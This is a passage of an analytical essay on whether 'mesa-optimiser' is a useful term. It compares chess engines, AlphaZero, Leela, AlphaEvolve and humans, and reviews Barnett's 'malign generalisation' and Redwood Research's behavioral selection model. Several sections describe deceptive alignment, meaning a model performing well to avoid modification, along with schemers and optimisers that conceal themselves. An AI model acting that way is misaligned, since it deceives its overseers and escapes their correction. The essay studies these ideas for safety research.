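A bolder version of the argument would count the chess engine as a mesa-optimiser of evolution as well as of its programmer. This works only if the relation is transitive, like "ancestor of" (your parent's ancestor is also your ancestor) rather than "parent of".

The definitions fit "parent of" better. A base optimiser finds a mesa-optimiser by searching among candidates, and evolution's candidates were organisms, not chess engines. Even if selection did maximise fitness, the two steps would look like this:

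$$b^* = \arg\max_{b} F(b), \qquad e^* = \arg\max_{e} W_{b^*}(e)$$

Here b is a brain, F(b) is its fitness, e is an engine, and W is how highly a programmer with the selected brain rates that engine. These formulas don't imply that e* is the best engine for the programmer's fitness. Suppose engine A wins 60% of its test games and takes four years of evenings to write, while engine B wins 55% and takes one year. A programmer who loves chess writes A, but if the three extra years would otherwise have gone into raising another child, B is better for the programmer's fitness.

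An optimiser can sometimes influence what its products go on to produce. Lehman (2025), writing about the discovered learning rule DiscoRL, compares such work to human evolution, because in both cases a slow learning process designs a faster one. DiscoRL's search criterion was the agents' performance, so it affected the agents as well as the rule. Evolution could have influenced early tools in a similar way, if people who made better spears left more children, but it has had no comparable chance to select among chess engines.

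### Naming the base optimiser

One reply to the triviality argument is that "mesa-optimiser" is a relative term, like "child". Everyone is somebody's child, so learning this about a stranger is uninformative, but learning whose child they are may be very informative. The LessWrong wiki's *Mesa-Optimization* uses the term this way when it calls humans mesa-optimisers "of natural selection".

Hubinger and colleagues do the same when they discuss Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's model of how very capable AI might develop. In this model, AI services develop other services, which develop still others, until the last ones carry out particular tasks. People take part at every layer, which gives them many chances to influence the result.

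Suppose service A builds B, B builds C, C builds D, and D plans train timetables. If all four search, B is a mesa-optimiser with respect to A and a meta-optimiser with respect to C, and C is the base optimiser that found D. Three of the four are mesa-optimisers, but the labels still help an engineer who finds that D cancels too many trains. The engineer can compare D's objective with the criterion C used to choose D and, if they match, check what B selected C for.

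Hubinger and colleagues also allow the whole chain from A to C to count as D's base optimiser. This doesn't make the relation transitive, because the chain includes C, which chose D. Similarly, one could say that evolution and the programmer together found the chess engine, but not that evolution alone did.

This reply seems to defeat the triviality argument, because a relation can hold almost everywhere and still be informative. But it makes "this system is a mesa-optimiser" an incomplete statement, like "this man is taller", rather than a warning. The reply also leaves open which base optimiser to name when there are several candidates. In the example of the engine that counted material, that choice determined whether the same mistake was an inner or an outer failure.

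### Narrower definitions

People who want the word "mesa-optimiser", without a qualifier, to remain a warning have to exclude some optimisers. The simplest way is to count only those found by an automated selection process, which is close to how specialists use the word. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies it to models trained by gradient descent, and adds that even one trained only to predict the next word might qualify.

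*Misaligned by Design* (2025), a study of the incentives that training gives to classifiers, is more restrictive still. It analyses a classifier "as if it were an optimizer" but doesn't claim that the classifier is a mesa-optimiser. It says that label seems to belong to reinforcement learning and to large models that might learn and optimise in context.

Whether selection is automated is only a rough guide to whether the result is something people worry about. A dog breeder who selects by hand may still end up with an animal whose motives nobody intended, while AlphaEvolve selects automatically and can produce a short program that anyone with the right training can read.

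A second way to narrow the term is to require that nobody specified the objective, following Hubinger and colleagues' remark that programmers do not specify the mesa-objective directly. This requirement explains why a classical chess engine seems like a poor example, since its programmer wrote down what each piece is worth. But people can specify part of an objective and leave the rest to training. They can also specify an objective they didn't choose, as when a programmer reverses a sign in the engine's code by mistake.

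The critic in the 2023 dispute about chess engines proposed a third restriction: a system contains a mesa-optimiser only if assuming a second optimiser with a different objective explains more than assuming a single optimiser with an objective that nobody wanted. An example from the critic's opponent, who used it to make another point, shows how this might work. A car dealer wants profit but pays a salesman for each car sold, so the salesman sells cars at a loss. Assuming a firm that wants profit and a salesman who wants commission explains both these sales and why the same firm haggles over the price of spare parts, whereas assuming a single optimiser that wants sales does not explain the haggling.

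The critic accepted that, under this standard, researchers will have no harmless mesa-optimisers to practise on if real ones appear only shortly before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.

This restriction also makes misalignment part of the definition. By the critic's standard, the robustly aligned maze agent would not be a mesa-optimiser, however much it searched, because its objective is the same as the base objective. Nobody could then ask how often mesa-optimisers are aligned, which is one of the main questions in the 2019 paper. It might also be impossible to classify an agent until something goes wrong, because while every door is red, the objectives "reach doors" and "reach red things" explain its behaviour equally well.

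### Six systems compared

The table applies the relative reading and the three restrictions to systems from earlier sections. These are the engine that counts material, Leela's network without its tree search, and the program AlphaEvolve improved, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices.

| System | Relative to which base optimiser? | Did automated selection find it? | Did nobody specify its objective? | Does a second optimiser explain more? |
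|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written chess engine | Its programmer, if they compared versions | No | No, the programmer did | No |
| AlphaZero | Its designers and gradient descent together | Only its evaluation | Partly | No |
| Leela's network, with learned look-ahead | Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Mesa-layer | Its designers, if they compared designs | Not the solver | Partly | For the layer, but not for the whole model |
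| AlphaEvolve's program | AlphaEvolve | Yes | Yes, no person did | Hardly |
| Human | Natural selection, read loosely, or lifetime learning | Yes, read loosely | Yes | Yes |

The chess engine counts as a mesa-optimiser only on the relative reading. When it takes a rook instead of giving checkmate, its badly chosen objective fully explains the move, without reference to a second optimiser.

AlphaZero and the mesa-layer get mixed verdicts because people wrote one part and training supplied another. AlphaZero's designers decided that its evaluation should forecast who wins, but training determined how it scores each position. The final column also depends on how much of the system one considers. The mesa-layer solves its own regression problem, and the best way to predict its output is to know this. But for the whole language model, the regression is just one step in predicting text, and Hubinger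 and colleagues apply the term "mesa-optimiser" to whole networks.

The critic's standard doesn't clearly count either Leela's network or AlphaEvolve's program as a mesa-optimiser, but the two raise very different concerns. Nobody asked for look-ahead inside Leela's network, and researchers needed careful experiments to find it. The network doesn't clearly qualify because its best-studied mistakes seem to come from a preference for safe moves, not from a rival goal. AlphaEvolve's program was meant to search from the start, and its loss is written in the code. That loss agrees so well with what AlphaEvolve rewards that assuming a separate goal explains little.

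Humans come closest to qualifying in every column. Someone who uses contraception is pursuing aims of their own, which explains the behaviour better than any account in which people simply seek fitness. But two of the verdicts depend on treating natural selection loosely as an optimiser and on setting aside the doubt about whether people have one stable objective.

### Which warnings the word carries

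The term has been used to warn of at least three things, which the triviality argument treats as one. A system might optimise without anyone intending it to, have an objective that nobody chose, or have an objective that nobody can read. All three warnings apply to Leela's network, provided its look-ahead counts as optimisation, but none applies to a short, well-written chess engine. AlphaEvolve's program has an objective that no person chose, but the optimisation was intended and people can read the loss.

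Unintended optimisation is a separate problem from a wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish it from a failure of robustness, in which a system stops doing well at its trained task in new conditions. A system might optimise exactly what its trainers rewarded, and the result could still be bad if the reward was an imperfect measure of what they wanted. A learned algorithm that did not optimise might never push the reward to the extremes where it stops being a good measure. In such a case, Hubinger and colleagues would sometimes prefer no mesa-optimiser to an aligned one.

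Suppose a company rewards a support program for short calls. A program that has only learned habits might talk briskly, while one that searches for the shortest possible call might find that it can hang up. The second program would serve the company worse, even though its objective matches the base objective perfectly. If every engineered optimiser counts, calling a program a mesa-optimiser would no longer warn readers about search that nobody intended, because people wanted most engineered optimisers to perform a search.

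The word also helps to describe a danger that depends on the relation itself. Hubinger and colleagues use *deceptive alignment* for the case in which a mesa-optimiser scores well on the base objective because it would otherwise be changed or discarded. They give three conditions:

- Its objective extends beyond the next update to its parameters.
- It can model the criterion that training selects for.
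- It expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

A classical chess engine can't be deceptively aligned. It represents positions and moves, not the people testing it, so it cannot play well in order to pass a test. Describing deceptive alignment requires naming both the system and the process that might change it. That is a good reason to keep some term that defines a system in relation to such a process, even if "mesa-optimiser" is not the ideal one.

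### Malign generalisation

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett recommended replacing *mesa-optimiser* with *malign generalisation* for most purposes, because he doubted whether people are optimisers. Malign generalisation happens when people train a system on one objective and it then behaves so badly in use that they would have preferred it to fail completely. Barnett took the term from Hjalmar Wijk, who had taken it, with a slightly different meaning, from Paul Christiano.

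Wei Dai asked Barnett what realistic danger he had in mind that did not involve mesa-optimisation. Barnett answered in 2020 with *Malign generalization without internal search*. He imagined an agent that learns to land a spacecraft on a pad that is always red in training. The agent learns a fixed list of responses. If the red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and if it is directly below, it runs both at 35%. In deployment, the pad is blue and a crater is red, so the agent steers competently into the crater.

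The lander never compares plans, so it is not an optimiser by the 2019 definition. But it fails in the same way as the maze agent that heads for red objects. Barnett concluded that this kind of failure does not require search, and the example seems to establish that much.

Barnett then argued that much more capable agents could have the same structure. Such an agent would recognise which situation it was in and call a suitable routine, such as one that proves a theorem or finds the fastest way to Paris. A commenter objected that finding the fastest route involves search. Barnett replied that the misalignment would lie in calling the routine in the wrong situation, not in the search itself, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

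Hubinger was not convinced, because he thought Barnett had described an optimiser whose objective depends on a list of conditions, which fits the 2019 framework well. Barnett responded with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. He thought it would be odd to say that this person maximises the probability of being a doctor in the heads worlds and a lawyer in the tails worlds. By that reasoning, one could say that a calculator maximises the probability of displaying whatever its code makes it display.

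Hubinger accepted that such objectives have separate pieces but saw no problem with that. He said that a fixed list of conditions is easy to interpret and that most of the difficult work happens in the search. He worried more about agents whose objective and search keep changing each other, as seems to happen in people. He also thought that only an agent that searches would be capable enough in new situations to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain" about this.

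Both have a point, because they want the description for different purposes. Someone looking for an objective inside the lander would find only thruster settings, so Barnett is right that a search for a stored goal could fail. But the lander is simple enough to test in a few dozen landscapes. If more dangerous systems do rely on search, researchers will want to know, and the term "malign generalisation" doesn't help with that.

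The newer term avoids the question of who counts as a base optimiser because it applies only to trained systems. It excludes hand-written engines, so nobody has to decide whether the programmer searched. However, it doesn't cover the support program that hangs up during training, because that program has done exactly what its reward favoured rather than generalised badly.

### Goals that differ from the selection criterion

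Replying to Barnett, a co-author of the 2019 paper said he was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, which he called *Optimisers*, but wanted to keep the claim that their own goals generally differ from the reward that selected them, which he called *Mesa≠Base*. He regretted that the word "mesa-optimiser" ties the two claims together, and wished there were a term for the second alone.

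Barnett thought this would be easy to arrange by redefining "mesa-optimiser" to cover any system that people can usefully interpret as having goals, whether or not it searches. The co-author wanted to leave open what goals are. He argued that they may be more than an interpretation, since neuroscientists can study how motivation works in the brain. He needed only to assume that a system's goal differs from the criterion used to select the system, and he could hardly imagine an account of goals that denied this.

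Another commenter distinguished three levels of worry. The examples here are based on the lander and the mazes:

- **Most general:** the system goes wrong in some arbitrary way when conditions change. A lander might meet blue ground for the first time and fire its thrusters wildly.
- **Middle:** the system goes wrong in a way that makes it sensible to say it has a goal, and the goal differs from the base objective. Barnett's lander, which reliably steers to red ground, is arguably an example.
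- **Most specific:** the system contains an explicit search, an explicit model of the world and an explicit measure of how good each outcome is. A network that plans routes to red objects would belong here.

The levels are nested, so a solution for the most general level would also work for the others. The commenter feared that most readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about the most specific level, and wanted people to test their ideas against the middle level instead. The co-author agreed, and admitted that he usually meant the middle level when he said "mesa-optimiser", although the official definition didn't allow it.

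A classical chess engine is an optimiser because it has an explicit search, a model of the game and an explicit measure of success, but these features were not what worried the commenters. The engine belongs at none of the scheme's three levels, because it had no training from which to generalise badly.

Mesa≠Base alone is probably too weak to serve as a warning. If a programmer can be a base optimiser, it is true of the engine that counts material, since the programmer wanted wins. It may also be true of systems that work well. The first stage of training a language model rewards it for predicting text, but hardly anyone wants an assistant whose only goal is to predict text. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted in 2025 from a document for Anthropic staff, Hubinger wrote that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned". He compared one of them, Claude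 3 Opus, with a median human rather than with its loss function. The test in such a case is whether the model's goals suit people, and they can do so partly because they differ from the training criterion.

### The term in 2025 and 2026

Two documents explain misalignment without requiring an inner optimiser. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two possible sources of misalignment. In *specification gaming*, the reward or the training data encourage something the designers did not want. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad results in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes nearly the same division. Its example of misgeneralisation is an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin,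 the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

This division handles the material count better than inner and outer alignment do. Counting material is a flawed specification whether a programmer writes it into an engine or uses it as a network's reward, so the mistake falls into the same category either way. But the division has no separate category for unintended optimisation, so it would leave out a network that learned to search and pursued exactly the right goal.

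Some authors still treat mesa-optimisation as a separate danger. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts goal misgeneralisation with a learned optimiser whose objective "diverges from the training objective outright", and warns that such an optimiser may conceal itself. The possibility of concealment is a real difference, but the two categories overlap more than this contrast suggests. The maze agent that plans its way to red objects is a learned optimiser whose goal misgeneralised from red doors.

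*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines an ideal form of agency that balances curiosity against empowerment, which is roughly how much control an agent's actions give it, and proposes to detect mesa-optimisers by how close they come to this ideal. This measure might help to find agents, but it can't settle the dispute over hand-written programs, because two systems that computed exactly the same function would presumably get the same score even if a programmer wrote one and gradient descent produced the other. A plain chess engine might also score low because it has no curiosity, although it clearly optimises.

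*The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, keeps the distinction between selection and goals but drops the requirement of search. It predicts which motivations training will favour by working out what a pattern of thinking would make the AI do, then how far those actions would help the pattern gain influence over the AI's behaviour in deployment. A simple tendency to reach for rubbish whenever the AI sees some counts as such a pattern, although it involves no search.

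Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from January 2026, lists three main kinds of motivation that this selection could favour equally. *Fitness-seekers* want the influence itself or a close cause of it. *Schemers* want something that the influence would later let them achieve. The third kind is a *kludge*, a jumble of other motives that together happen to produce the right behaviour. Suppose three coding assistants all pass every test in training, one because it wants high scores, one because it wants to be deployed and pursue a plan of its own, and one because it likes tidy code and dislikes complaints. Nobody could tell them apart by their results, but they might act very differently once the tests stopped.

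*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes this point in general terms, and its author also concedes that the model leaves out important influences. The main one is reflection, since an AI that thinks about its own motives may change them. Selection would then explain the AI's original motives, but not necessarily the ones it ended up acting on.
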